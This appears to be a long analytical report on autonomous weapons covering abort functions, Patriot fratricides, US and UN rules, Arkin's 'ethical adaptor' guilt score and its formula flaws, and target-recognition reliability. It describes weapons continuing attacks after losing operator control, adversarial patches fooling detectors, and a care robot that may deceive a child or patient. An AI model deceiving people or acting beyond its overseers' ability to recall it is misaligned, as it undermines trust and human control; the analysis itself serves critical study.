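Air-defence forces have long distinguished between withholding the next shot and stopping one already in flight. In the US military's official dictionary, "cease engagement" means that a unit stops firing at a target but lets missiles already in flight continue to it. "Hold fire" is an emergency order to stop firing and, if technically possible, to prevent missiles in flight from intercepting. Arkin's governor can do something like "cease engagement" but not "hold fire".

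Some loitering munitions let an operator call off an attack at a late stage. AeroVironment, the American maker of the Switchblade, advertises a "wave-off" function that lets the operator abandon an attack and later attack the same target or a different one. Israel Aerospace Industries says its Harop can also abort an attack and return to circling. With the Altius, made by the American company Anduril, the operator makes the final decision to engage or abort after the drone has found a possible target, according to a 2023 interview with the company's chief executive cited by Just Security.

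An operator can wave off an attack only while the radio link holds. Just Security notes that earlier versions of the Switchblade 600 could keep pursuing a selected target after losing the link. This helps against jamming, but it means the attack can continue after the operator has lost the ability to call it off.

Other weapons destroy themselves if they find no target. In its original autonomous mode, Britain's Brimstone missile searches for vehicles inside an area set before launch and self-destructs if it finds none. Germany's SMArt 155 artillery shell releases two submunitions that search for armoured vehicles and self-destruct in the same way. The 2008 treaty banning cluster munitions encourages this kind of design by exempting weapons with fewer than ten submunitions if each one can detect and engage a single target, has electronic self-destruction and self-deactivation, and meets a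 minimum weight.

These mechanisms prevent a weapon from hitting something at random or lying unexploded in a field. They do much less to fulfil the legal duty to cancel an attack, because the sensor checks only whether an object looks like a target, and a tank still does after its crew has climbed out with raised hands. No publicly documented weapon in service appears to recognise a surrender and call off its own attack. That judgement remains with human operators, when they can see the target and signal the weapon in time.

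Holding fire can be hard even with people at the controls. On 23 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot air-defence battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado returning to base and killed both airmen. The British military inquiry found that the system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radar missile, using criteria that were much too broad. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their communications equipment was still in transit, so they reached battalion headquarters through a radio relay with a nearby battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They fired because they believed they were defending themselves. The inquiry concluded that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

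Waiting would have been the right decision, but it would have looked very dangerous, because a delay could have killed the crew if the track had been a real missile. Arkin's argument that a robot can risk holding fire does not easily apply to a weapon that protects people, because a delay endangers them.

On 2 April another Patriot unit shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. The weapons analyst Paul Scharre describes what happened in *Army of None* (2018). After the Tornado incident, Patriot units had kept their launchers on standby to prevent automatic firing. When what looked like a ballistic missile appeared on the screens, an officer ordered the launchers to "ready". The system was in automatic mode, so it fired immediately without an order to fire.

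Standby stayed in force until it was lifted. The fault was that lifting it also restarted the attack. A safer design would still require a separate decision to fire, based on fresh evidence, after standby was lifted.

A 2005 review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that the Patriot was largely automatic and that its crews had learned to trust the software. It also noted that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties past as many as 60 Patriot units, which created millions of chances for error. In a war that large, even a failure rate that looks tiny in testing can lead to deaths.

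### The wording of the US directive

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09, requires testing to give sufficient confidence that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons "complete engagements within a timeframe and geographic area" that fits the commander's and operator's intentions and other relevant constraints. A weapon that cannot do so "will terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

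This rule clearly covers the limits on time and area. It covers the other triggers only if planners include them among the constraints. Losing the link does not by itself require a weapon to stop, but a weapon that breaches a limit while out of contact must terminate the engagement because it cannot obtain operator input. The directive's glossary does not define "engagement", which leaves some doubt about whether terminating one means diverting a missile in flight or just ceasing fire.

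The department's principle that AI should be "governable" requires "the ability to disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". The directive defines an operator-supervised weapon as one designed so that people can intervene and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A weapon with a 20-second flight and an operator who needs 10 seconds to decide would be hard to reconcile with that definition.

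Before development begins, senior officials must verify that a new autonomous weapon can end engagements as the rule requires. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review when there is an urgent military need, and some defensive weapons are exempt. The directive states that reducing the risk of failure does not mean "never engaging targets".

In June 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive within 90 days. That deadline passed by late September, but as of early December the 2023 text still appears to be the latest public version. Just Security recommended clearer definitions and gave an example that also applies to calling off attacks. Commanders send a drone swarm against a particular formation of tanks, but the tanks scatter before it arrives. It is unclear whether the swarm may hunt the tanks individually or has lost the target that a person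 approved. Under a cautious halt rule, the swarm would ask for approval again if the formation broke up.

### Limits in the UN talks

The UN's Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems (GGE on LAWS) spent three years on possible rules. Its *Rolling text* (2025), a draft dated 18 December, contained measures very close to the triggers for time, area and faults. It said that states should restrict "the types of targets, duration, geographical scope and the number of engagements", keep the weapon within "a defined perimeter", and make sure that people can switch it off in time "and/or" that it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.

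Because of the "and/or", a missile that self-destructs after ten minutes would satisfy the last measure even if nobody could recall it before then. These measures also use the word "should", so the binding part of the duty to cancel comes from elsewhere in the draft. States may use such weapons only in accordance with the law of war, including precautions in attack.

Another measure would stop a weapon from significantly changing its own mission parameters without human intervention. This is clearly meant to prevent it from widening its zone or adding targets, but the literal wording would also restrict a weapon that tightened its own limits after something went wrong. A better version would ban only changes that allow more force.

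The December wording had only provisional consensus, and delegations debated it in Geneva in March 2026, as Varella (2026) reported for a women's peace organisation. In August the International Committee of the Red Cross urged states to keep all the existing elements. It also proposed a ban on autonomous weapons that target people directly, which would remove most of the need for a machine to recognise surrender (ICRC, 2026).

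The group changed the text of its final report before adopting it by consensus on 4 September. According to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* preparations, Austria complained that a few delegations had demanded late changes, some of them fundamental, and that "important paragraphs" had been removed. The chair's summary of the adopted text mentions human judgement and control, measures to reduce risk, and accountability, but does not specify limits on duration or a means of deactivation. The December draft is therefore a poor guide to what states accepted.

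The November review conference failed to open treaty negotiations, so at the end of 2026 no treaty specifically requires an autonomous weapon to have an abort function. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) attributes the failure to American and Russian opposition. Some states also read the agreed elements narrowly. In another United Nations transcript, Turkey said that the references to human control create no new legal standards and do not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. On that reading, a state could field a missile that nobody can recall, as long as it could still use the missile lawfully.

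## The ethical adaptor: withdrawing weapons after unexpected harm

If a drone's software underestimates the blast of a bomb and people in a nearby house die, the governor will use the same faulty estimate when it checks the next bomb. Calling off one attack does not correct the estimate. The ethical adaptor responds to such mistakes by keeping a guilt score, a number that rises after unexpected harm or after criticism from people on the robot's own side, and withdrawing weapons as the score goes up.

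The design has two levels. During the mission, a run-time halt ends the robot's use of force once the score gets too high. After the mission, after-action reflection would look for the causes of the harm and use them to set new prohibitions for later missions.

At both levels the adaptor may only restrict force. It can withdraw a weapon or add a prohibition, but it cannot restore a weapon or add an obligation to fire. A mistaken change can therefore prevent a lawful attack or leave soldiers without support they were counting on, but it can't permit a shot that the governor would otherwise have blocked.

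The halt rule is short:

IF guilt score > maximum THEN E = ∅

E is the set of lethal responses that satisfy the constraints, so the rule leaves the robot with no permitted way to use lethal force. The robot cannot fire again until people have carried out an after-action review, unless an operator takes responsibility for cancelling the halt. It can stay in the field as an unarmed scout.

In the design planned in Arkin's 2007 report, the guilt variable would probably have been a simple yes or no, and a robot would have gone from fully armed to harmless in one step. *An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) presents a prototype that instead uses a score with many possible values and withdraws weapons in stages. The designer sorts the weapons into classes of similar destructive power, each with its own limit on the score. The most destructive class has the lowest limit, so the robot loses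 its bombs first.

Withdrawing weapons in stages makes it practical to respond to small errors. If the system could only halt completely, a commander would want a high limit, because otherwise a single damaged building could end the mission. The limit can be much lower if the first penalty is only the loss of the bombs.

### Borrowing guilt from psychology

Psychologists distinguish guilt, which concerns a particular act, from shame, which concerns the whole person. Guilt tends to make people change their behaviour, so Arkin and colleagues thought it was a good model for a component that corrects particular errors.

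According to Arkin's report to the Army, 59% of survey respondents thought sympathy would be beneficial in a military robot, compared with 49% for guilt, and 75% were against anger. Arkin's group considered compassion but found few models of it that a programmer could use. They argued that a robot that keeps strictly to the law of war exhibits compassion anyway, because the law already contains a good deal of it in its protections for civilians and the wounded. This is true of the compassion the law requires, but a soldier who decides not to shoot a sleeping enemy is showing mercy beyond that, which a robot following the rules would not show.

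For the mathematics they turned to a model that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck published in 2003:

ln[P / (1 − P)] = a(β − θ)

P is the probability that a person feels guilty in a given situation. β (which stood for behaviours earlier) now measures how strongly the situation induces guilt, θ is the person's threshold for guilt, and a is a weight for the situation. The probability is 50% when β equals θ, and about 88% when a is 1 and β is 2 higher than θ.

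The adaptor drops the probability and treats the right-hand side as an amount of guilt:

guilt added = a(β − θ)

β = σ₁β₁ + σ₂β₂ + σ₃β₃ + σ₄β₄ + operator input

Here θ is a threshold set for each robot at the start of the mission. β₁ to β₄ measure different kinds of harm from a strike, and σ₁ to σ₄ are their weights. Operator input is an extra amount from the people supervising the robot. The scaling factor a lies between 0 and 1 and depends on the military necessity of the mission. The adaptor adds the result to the running score.

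The prototype used these weights:

| Harm from the strike | Weight |
|---|---|
| Friendly casualties | ∞ |
| Noncombatant casualties | 1 |
| Noncombatant casualties beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's military necessity allows | 25 |

The scaling factor was 1 for a mission of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The group chose all these numbers arbitrarily and presented them as placeholders. The adaptor's form therefore comes from the psychological model, but the model provides no evidence that any of the adaptor's values are right. The group suggested that designers could find better values through simulation or machine learning.

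### The trigger and the published strike

The adaptor doesn't make this calculation after every shot. After each weapon release, the robot makes a battle damage assessment from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. For each kind of harm i, the adaptor then checks whether

dᵢ − d̂ᵢ > tᵢ

where dᵢ is the harm that the assessment found, d̂ᵢ is the harm that the governor predicted before firing, and tᵢ is a margin that the designer sets. With a margin of 0 for noncombatant casualties, one unexpected casualty is enough to start the calculation. With a margin of 2, the robot could kill two more civilians than predicted in every strike, all day, without adding anything to its score.

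The group demonstrated the adaptor with a simulated helicopter drone that patrolled between two kill zones. The drone carried guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun, each in its own class. The mission's military necessity was medium, so the scaling factor was 0.75. The maximum score was 100.

In the first kill zone the drone bombed an enemy unit. It had predicted no civilian casualties and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then found that the bomb had killed two noncombatants, and the drone itself detected severe damage to a civilian building nearby. The sum was:

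0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75

This exceeded the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disabled them for the rest of the mission. In the second kill zone the drone had to use a Hellfire, which again caused more noncombatant casualties than the drone had predicted. The score reached the maximum, so the adaptor disabled every weapon.

Arkin and colleagues describe the second strike without giving its point total, but the score after the first strike sets a minimum. That score was 57.75, so the second strike had to add more than 42.25 to take it past 100. Dividing 42.25 by 0.75 gives 56.3 weighted points, so with whole-number points the strike had to contribute at least 57. A strike with the same casualties as the first and no building damage would have contributed only 52, leaving the score at 96.75, and the drone could have kept at least one of its weapons.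 If no building was damaged, either the Hellfire killed at least seven noncombatants or the harm was at least two steps worse than predicted.

### Problems in the formula

The step in the example does not follow the definition. The bomb killed two people, yet the third term is 1. Arkin and colleagues explain that "low" levels of harm occurred where the drone had predicted none, which they treat as an underestimate of one magnitude. The third and fourth terms therefore count levels on a scale such as none, low, medium and high. They also measure from the predicted harm, whereas the definition measures from the harm that military necessity allows.

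The governor's table of tolerated harm allows low civilian harm for every target above the lowest level of military necessity. If the adaptor had used that table and kept to the definition, neither the two deaths nor the damage to the building would have counted as excessive. The score would have been 0.75 × 2 = 1.5 instead of 57.75, and the drone would presumably still have been allowed to use its bombs.

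Counting in steps also makes the score insensitive to the number of dead. When the drone predicted no harm, the first death adds 51 weighted points and the second adds 1. Suppose a strike under that prediction kills 20 people, which the scale classes as medium harm, and damages no buildings. The score rises by 0.75 × (20 + 100) = 90, which would not trigger the full halt on its own. If the scale stops at "high", harm also can't be classed as worse than predicted when the prediction was already "high". The governor permits such attacks on targets at the highest level of military necessity, so the robot could cause any number of deaths in these attacks without setting off a trigger that compares categories. A trigger that compared numbers of people would avoid this.

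The published sum works only because θ and the operator input are both zero, although the example doesn't state either value. If θ were 10 and a strike added one weighted point, the formula would give 0.75 × (1 − 10) = −6.75, so killing somebody would lower the score. A negative value is harmless in the psychological model, where it only means that the person probably doesn't feel guilty. When the same expression is used as an amount of guilt, the designer has to replace negative results with zero. The group says that the score can only rise during a mission, which would require such a safeguard, but the formula doesn't include one.

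The operator input needs similar care. If operators could enter negative numbers, they could cancel part of the penalty for a strike without openly overriding the adaptor. The scaling factor also applies to the operator's input, so criticism worth 20 points adds 20 on a mission of low military necessity but only 10 on one of high necessity. A supervisor's warning probably should not count for less because the mission is important.

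The formula can also produce 0 × ∞, which mathematicians leave undefined but the group treats as zero. This does no harm on paper, where the intended meaning is clear. In the floating-point arithmetic that most computers use, however, zero times infinity gives a special value called "not a number". Adding anything to that value leaves it unchanged, and a test of whether it is greater than 100 returns false. If a programmer copied the formula directly, the adaptor could lose its ability to disarm the robot after the first strike without a friendly casualty. The prototype evidently avoided this, since it produced 57.75. The simplest solution is to take friendly casualties out of the sum and give them a separate rule that halts the robot at once.

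### Tolerated deaths and important missions

The infinite weight for friendly casualties looks especially harsh next to the weight of 1 for each noncombatant death within the number that military necessity allows. At medium necessity, a robot would have to cause 134 such deaths to pass 100, while the death of one soldier from its own side would disarm it immediately.

This has some legal logic, because a friendly casualty almost always shows that something has gone wrong, while a civilian death that the commander expected and lawfully accepted does not. But an *unexpected* civilian death also shows that something has gone wrong, and the formula gives it a finite weight.

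The trigger may not count deaths that the governor predicted and tolerated. If the governor predicts ten civilian deaths and ten people die, the difference is zero. Arkin and colleagues say that the second term ignores the difference between predicted and actual harm, which might mean that every death counts. But they also say that the adaptor computes an amount only after it has found a guilt-inducing strike. On the more natural reading, the ten deaths add nothing, while an eleventh would bring all eleven into the sum. Neither the governor nor the adaptor would then keep a running total of civilian deaths, so a robot whose predictions are accurate could keep killing civilians as long as the governor approved each attack.

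Important missions also accumulate guilt more slowly. For the published strike, and for deaths within the tolerated number, the three scaling factors give:

| Military necessity of the mission | Scaling factor | Score from one such strike | Strikes needed to pass 100 | Tolerated deaths needed to pass 100, if they count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 2 | 101 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 2 | 134 |
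| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 3 | 201 |

The group writes that on high-priority missions "significant amounts of collateral damage are acceptable" without adding much guilt. Proportionality gives some support for this, but the governor already accounts for the target's importance when it sets the limit on predicted harm. The scaling factor then adds a similar allowance for harm that nobody predicted.

The adaptor is supposed to react to evidence that the robot's predictions are unreliable, and a mission's importance does not make them more reliable. Importance is a reason to accept the risk of using a doubtful machine, which is a decision for a commander. It would be clearer to let the score rise at the same rate on every mission and have the commander set a higher limit for important ones, so that anyone who reads the mission file can see the choice. The published range allows a factor of 0, at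 which no number of civilian deaths would disarm the robot.

### What losing the bombs can fix

Withdrawing the most destructive weapon is a good response to one kind of error, in which the robot correctly identifies an enemy unit but underestimates the blast. A smaller weapon should then hurt fewer people nearby.

Withdrawing weapons does much less to address a wrong identification. Suppose a drone bombs a wedding party that it has labelled as enemy troops. The adaptor withdraws the bombs, but the drone can still mistake another wedding party for troops and fire a missile at it. The second attack may kill fewer people, but the drone should not have attacked any of them. Raising the certainty threshold τ or halting attacks immediately would address that error better. An adaptor that distinguished between the two errors could keep the smaller weapons after a bad blast estimate and stop all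 attacks after a bad identification. The prototype counts the harm from both errors in the same score, so its response depends on how many people died and how badly buildings were damaged, whatever the cause.

The score also doesn't distinguish faulty predictions from bad luck. A prediction of civilian harm is an average over possible outcomes, so the actual harm will sometimes be higher even if the software is working perfectly. Suppose a drone makes ten strikes and correctly predicts an average of one civilian death per strike. Five strikes kill two civilians each and the other five kill none. The total is ten, as predicted, but with a margin of zero the adaptor would respond five times. On a long mission, even a well-calibrated robot would probably disarm itself.

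Withdrawing weapons unnecessarily is the safer error, and many people would be glad to see a robot disarm itself after five strikes that each killed two civilians. But unnecessary withdrawals could lead commanders to allow generous margins for unexpected harm, which would hide real faults. The adaptor could also compare total predicted harm with total actual harm over many strikes. Ten strikes that killed 30 people instead of the predicted ten would be strong evidence of a faulty estimate. This comparison should only add restrictions, so that a run of strikes that happened to do less harm than predicted could not restore weapons already withdrawn.

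The partial restrictions end with the mission, and the group's published rule requires a review only after the score has reached its maximum. A drone that scored 57.75 in the morning could land, begin a new mission in the afternoon with its bombs enabled and its score at zero, and repeat the error before anyone had found the cause. To prevent this, any weapon the adaptor withdraws should stay disabled until somebody has explained the unexpected harm.

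### Too late, and badly named

An obvious objection is that the adaptor acts only after the system has hurt people. In the simulation, two noncombatants died before the adaptor withdrew the drone's bombs, and more died before it withdrew the remaining weapons. Arkin and colleagues do not dispute this, but reply that the system becomes steadily less destructive when outcomes are uncertain or differ from its predictions. They consider being able to "throw down one's arms" after unexpected events better than having no such mechanism.

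This is a good reply to anyone who would deploy the same weapon without an adaptor, but not to someone who would not deploy it at all. It would also be a mistake to loosen the governor because the adaptor is expected to correct any errors, since people will have died before it makes its first correction.

The adaptor could act earlier if it also learned from near misses. A bomb that lands 300 metres off target in an empty field adds nothing to the score because it harms nobody, but the same error over a town might kill dozens of people. The robot could compare where each weapon landed with where it should have landed, and withdraw that type of weapon after a large error. Airlines investigate near misses for the same reason. The adaptor would then check the robot's accuracy as well as respond to casualties, though still only after the robot had fired.

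Other critics object to the word "guilt". In *Killing Made Easy*, the roboticist Sharkey (2012) notes that Arkin had begun to talk about adding sympathy and guilt to robots, and argues that such terms "confuse the important safety issues and create false expectations". He would rather speak of safety constraints that reduce civilian deaths, which he considers the real value of the work. He also points out that nobody can punish a robot, because switching it off would matter no more to it than to his washing machine, and threatening to damage the washing machine would not make it wash better.

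Arkin and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that guilt refers to the value of a variable and "by no means" implies that the robot has any inner sense of guilt. Sharkey's point about punishment doesn't count against the mechanism, because the adaptor is not meant to deter the robot. It works like a valve that shuts off the water when a washing machine leaks, whether or not the machine feels anything.

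Sharkey is right that "guilt" is a misleading name, though, and a footnote does little to correct it. In law, guilt means responsibility for a crime. The adaptor's score can rise after a lawful attack, since proportionality depends on the harm an attacker expects, and it can stay at zero through a series of unlawful ones. Sharkey also worries that the related idea of an "artificial conscience" could shift the blame for civilian deaths from the chain of command to the weapon. The project's own survey suggests that some people would accept this shift. Although respondents blamed robots less than any other party, 40% held an autonomous robot responsible for its own lethal errors to a significant or very significant extent. A name such as "unexpected-harm score" would have described the same software without this risk.

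The guilt metaphor has also made the design easier to misreport. In the prototype, only an operator's override can lower the score during a mission, but a HuffPost opinion piece compares the score to a bank account and says that guilt "decays" with time, especially if the robot kills enemies. The mistake is natural, since human guilt often fades. If the score did decay, a robot could regain the use of its bombs by waiting, even if nobody had found out why it killed the wrong people. If killing enemies also lowered the score, the robot could offset civilian deaths that way.

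The same piece dismisses ethical programming as "a rhetorical device", more like performance art than a technical solution. That is too harsh on the adaptor, because its basic idea, that a machine should lose the ability to do more damage after causing unexpected harm, is ordinary safety engineering. The criticism fits the borrowed psychology better. Smits and De Boeck's account of guilt includes an urge to make amends, which the published adaptor leaves out. A machine that had wounded civilians could at least send their location to medical teams, and this would take less code than the formula.

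### Learning after the mission

After-action reflection was meant to keep the same accident from happening again. Withdrawing a robot's weapons at run time does not correct the faulty rule, map or blast estimate that caused the harm. Under the plan, reflection on the causes of the guilt could produce new prohibitions, which the governor would enforce on later missions. This component never became part of the prototype, and Arkin and colleagues wrote that it "remains to be implemented".

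Writing new rules would have been harder to automate. Software only has to compare two numbers to disable a bomb, but a new rule depends on working out what went wrong, and a single accident fits many explanations. After the first strike in the simulation, investigators might forbid bombing near civilian buildings, bombing without a recent image of the area, or bombing that kind of enemy unit. Any of these rules would have prevented the two deaths, but they have very different effects on later missions. Choosing between them requires investigating how the accident happened, probably with a person leading the investigation.

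Because changes may only restrict force, a badly chosen prohibition can block lawful attacks but cannot cause an unlawful one. Over several years, though, the prohibitions would pile up. Some would overlap, and others would concern a sensor the manufacturer had since replaced. If the machine can never remove them, people must review the list from time to time. Without a record of which accident led to each prohibition, they can't tell an outdated one from one that still protects somebody.

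A new prohibition is also easy to copy, which gives machines an advantage over soldiers. A lesson that one platoon learns may take months to reach the rest of an army, but a rule written after one drone's accident could by that evening reach every drone that runs the same software and therefore probably has the same fault.

The prototype's guilt score applies to a single robot. Suppose ten identical drones each make one strike like the published one. Together they kill 20 noncombatants and badly damage ten buildings. Each drone has a score of 57.75, so it loses its bombs but can still fire its missiles. A shared score would pass 100 after the second strike, and if the other drones received the update quickly enough, the remaining eight strikes would not take place.

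Sharing restrictions is militarily risky because a single false report could disarm the whole fleet. An enemy might fake civilian casualties or forge messages to cause this. As long as each drone accepts only restrictions from the others, forged messages could not make the drones more dangerous, but they could leave soldiers without air support during a battle. A reasonable compromise would be to share the withdrawal of bombs automatically but require a person to confirm a full halt of the fleet. Restrictions should also apply only to drones that share the suspected cause. If that cause is a fault in a new software version, for example, drones running older versions could continue.

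### From guilt to empathy

Arkin's later work on moral emotions moved away from weapons. In *Moral Emotions for Robots*, a short paper that still acknowledged the Army's funding, he hoped to extend the approach to compassion, empathy, sympathy and remorse in robots that care for children or old people. He recognised the risk that giving robots artificial emotions deliberately encourages people to become attached to machines.

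The group then adapted the formula for its health-care robot, which mediates between Parkinson's patients and their caregivers. Arkin, Scheutz and Tickle-Degnen, in *Preserving Dignity in Patient Caregiver Relationships Using Moral Emotions and Robots*, replace guilt with empathy:

empathy = a(β − θ)

β now measures how strongly the situation calls for empathy, and a depends on how necessary an empathic response is. The robot expresses the result through words, gestures and its distance from people.

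The care robot uses the same equation as the weapon but lacks the feature that made the adaptor safe. A higher guilt score leaves a weapon with fewer options, so an error in the score can only make it too restrained. A higher empathy score makes a care robot do more, and a robot that misreads a patient might express unwelcome or patronising concern. This is much less dangerous than a bomb, but the success of one version would be little evidence that the other works.

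A later project at Georgia Tech and Penn State gave moral emotions a larger role. Arkin, Borenstein and Wagner (2019), in *Competing Ethical Frameworks Mediated by Moral Emotions in HRI*, describe a robot that applies several ethical theories, including utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, and Kant's ethics, which judges them by duties. When the theories conflict, a model of the emotions involved determines which one the robot follows. In one test case, the robot plays a game with a child and may lose on purpose if the child seems upset. In another, it helps an old person sort pills, where a small deception might reduce frustration but could also affect safety. The researchers planned to compare the robot's choices with those of ethics experts and with what ordinary people do.

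In this role an emotion can permit an action that a rule would forbid, such as deceiving the child, which a strict Kantian robot would never do. That may suit a board game, but the paper does not propose it for weapons, where it would violate the principle that the adaptor may only restrict force.

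## What the machine must know: targets, expected harm and actual damage

The governor uses a label for the target, a certainty value for that label and an estimate of the harm to civilians. The adaptor uses a count of the people an attack hurt. If any of this information is wrong, the weapon can kill the wrong people even if its software applies the law perfectly. Arkin's group assumed that accurate target recognition would become possible and did not work on it, so evidence on whether machines can supply this information has to come from other sources.

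### What "95% certain" means

Suppose the certainty threshold τ is 0.95 and a drone labels a man as a combatant with a certainty of 0.96. The governor will treat the man as identified. Whether that is safe depends on calibration, which is how closely a machine's certainty matches how often it is right. *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) explains that in a calibrated detector, about 80% of the labels with a score of 0.8 are correct.

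Engineers measure the mismatch with the expected calibration error. They sort the labels into bins by score, find the gap between the average score and the share of correct labels in each bin, and average the gaps, giving more weight to fuller bins. In the notation of *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (2025):

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

Bₘ is the set of labels in bin m, N is the total number of labels, acc is the share that are correct, and conf is the average score.

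The average can hide the errors that matter most for a weapon. Suppose a detector gives 950 labels a score of 0.60 and gets 60% of them right, and gives another 50 labels a score of 0.96 but gets only 76% right. The expected calibration error is only 0.05 × 20, or one percentage point. But the 50 labels scored 0.96 are the only ones above τ, so only they can lead to a shot, and 12 of them are wrong.

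Calibration also tends to worsen in unfamiliar conditions. *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026) reports an experiment in which software that reads digits had a calibration error of about 1.5 points on familiar kinds of image and 16.2 on a collection it had not trained on. Digits are far simpler than people seen through smoke, so the result shows that the problem exists but not how large it would be for a weapon. Engineers can correct the scores with labelled examples from the new setting, but an army entering a new country will have few.

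### Few combatants among many civilians

A detector that rarely makes mistakes can still be wrong about half of the people it flags. Suppose a town has 5,000 people and 100 of them are combatants. A detector that flags 95% of combatants and 2% of civilians would flag 95 combatants and 98 civilians, so a person it flags is slightly more likely to be a civilian than a combatant.

In general, the share of flagged people who are combatants is:

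p·s / [p·s + (1 − p)·f]

Here p is the share of combatants in the population, s is the share of combatants the detector catches, and f is the share of civilians it wrongly flags. In the town, p is 0.02 and 49% of the detector's flags are correct. At a front line where half of the 5,000 people are combatants, the same detector flags 2,375 combatants and 50 civilians, so 98% of its flags are correct. For 95% of its flags in the town to be correct, the detector could wrongly flag at most 5 civilians, so f would have to fall from 2% to about 0.1%.

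This also affects the certainty value. Suppose engineers calibrate a detector on images in which half of the people are combatants. A score of 0.95 then means odds of 19 to 1 that the person is a combatant. In the town, there are 49 non-combatants for every combatant, so the odds become 19 to 49, and the same score means a probability of 28%. A governor that compares the uncorrected 0.95 with τ would approve the target. The designer could correct the score, but would need an estimate of how many combatants are in the town, and the army is often still trying to find that out.

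A second look helps if its errors are independent of those in the first. The detector would then twice flag about 90 combatants and only 2 civilians. Changing the viewing angle, as Arkin suggests for doubtful targets, could therefore greatly reduce random errors. It would do little to protect a farmer who carries a rifle to guard his animals, because he will look like a fighter from every angle.

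The example of the farmer also shows that the law depends on facts a camera cannot record. As Article 36 explains, the lawful human targets are members of a state's armed forces, members of an organised armed group with a continuous combat function, and civilians while they take a direct part in the fighting. Sensors detect shapes, features and gestures that stand in for these categories. A uniform is a good stand-in, but many armed groups don't wear one, and a cook without a combat function may carry the same rifle as the group's fighters.

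### How well machines recognise military targets

Most public tests of military recognition measure something easier than telling military targets from civilians and civilian objects. Shuvo, Panth and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Analysis of Military Detection Using Drone Imagery Across Multiple Visual Spectrums*, trained a detector on 1,700 drone images with seven labels. The labels included "soldier" but none for civilians, so the test could not show whether the detector would mistake a civilian for a soldier. Liezenga, Nijskens and colleagues (2026), in *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition*, filmed people and vehicles at military sites in France and Norway, but put tanks and family cars in the same category. The REBAR benchmark included civilians, and its drone was good at telling them from enemies, though only in simulation.

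The detectors that Liezenga and colleagues tested had difficulty even finding the people and vehicles. The researchers used average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a detector misses objects, reports objects that are not there or draws its boxes in the wrong place. The best detector scored 29.3. On a stricter version of the measure, none reached 10 for small objects seen from the air, an armed drone's usual view. An army could do better, because nobody had trained these detectors on military images. The detectors also sometimes lost points for leaving a tank's gun barrel outside the box. The researchers concluded that training on military images is still essential.

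Camouflage sharply lowers detection scores even after such training. Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), in *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 types of military vehicle. It scored 86.6 on vehicles without camouflage and 56.8 on vehicles under branches, nets or special coverings. Most of the photographs were close-ups in which the vehicle was still easy to see, so the main difficulty was telling one type from another. The test vehicles included the Russian T-90 and German Leopard 2 tanks, and confusing those two in Ukraine could mean attacking one's own side. When the researchers used an image generator to add camouflage to some of the training photographs, the score on camouflaged vehicles rose to 69.9. An army can therefore recover some of the loss if it can predict the enemy's camouflage.

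A network may score highly on a standard vehicle recognition test without recognising the vehicles at all. *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (Shaya, 2026) examined networks that identify vehicles in radar images. One network was right 99% of the time on a widely used set of ten military vehicle types. When Shaya blanked out the vehicle in every image and retrained the network, it still identified the missing vehicle's type from the surrounding ground 73% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing.

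This shortcut fails when the ground changes. On a newer dataset with 40 types of civilian vehicle, the network was right 96.8% of the time in the kinds of scene it had trained on and 22.8% in new ones. Hiding the background in both training and testing raised accuracy in new scenes to 30.8%, which suggests the background had contributed to the errors. A different network, pretrained on about 180,000 radar images, was right only 16.8% of the time in the new scenes. Changing the angle of the radar also reduced accuracy, to an average of 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away and 26% when it was 45 degrees away.

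Shaya's last experiment is the most worrying for a governor. The network had training images of most vehicle types from the test angle, but for a few types its nearest images were 45 degrees away. It recognised only 9% of the images of those few types, and labelled most of the rest as types it had been trained on from the test angle. Arkin's rule forbids lethal force in situations the constraints don't cover, but a governor can't apply that rule if the network labels an unfamiliar vehicle as a familiar type.

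These failures happened without anyone trying to fool the machine, but an enemy can also disguise a target. *When appearance and motion disagree* (2026), a paper on uncrewed boats, reports that detectors found undisguised boats 91–96% of the time and labelled them correctly 84–96% of the time. It cites an earlier experiment in which a printed patch on a car made a detector call it a bus in more than 90% of trials, including physical ones. A tank mistaken for a bus would escape attack. It would be worse for civilians if a patch made a detector mistake a bus for a tank, because the weapon could then attack the passengers. Inflatable tanks and other decoys exploit the same weakness. An attack on a decoy would waste a missile, and if the decoy were in a village, it would also endanger everyone who lives there.

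### Recognising surrender and wounds

No published study appears to measure how reliably a machine recognises surrender. The closest evidence comes from medical robots that look for wounded people, since people too badly hurt to fight are *hors de combat*, as are those who surrender.

*A Bayesian Reasoning Framework for Robotic Systems in Autonomous Casualty Triage* (Rusiecki, Morales and colleagues, 2026) describes a team's entry in a DARPA competition. The team's flying and walking robots searched two simulated disaster scenes with 20 casualties, a mix of volunteers and mannequins, in conditions that included fog, dust and debris. For each casualty, the robots had to report nine signs, such as severe bleeding, open eyes and normal movement. Image analysis and the other sensor software got 14% of all the signs right. Adding a network of medical rules that filled in missing signs from the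 others, for example by inferring heavy bleeding from a lost leg, raised this to 53%.

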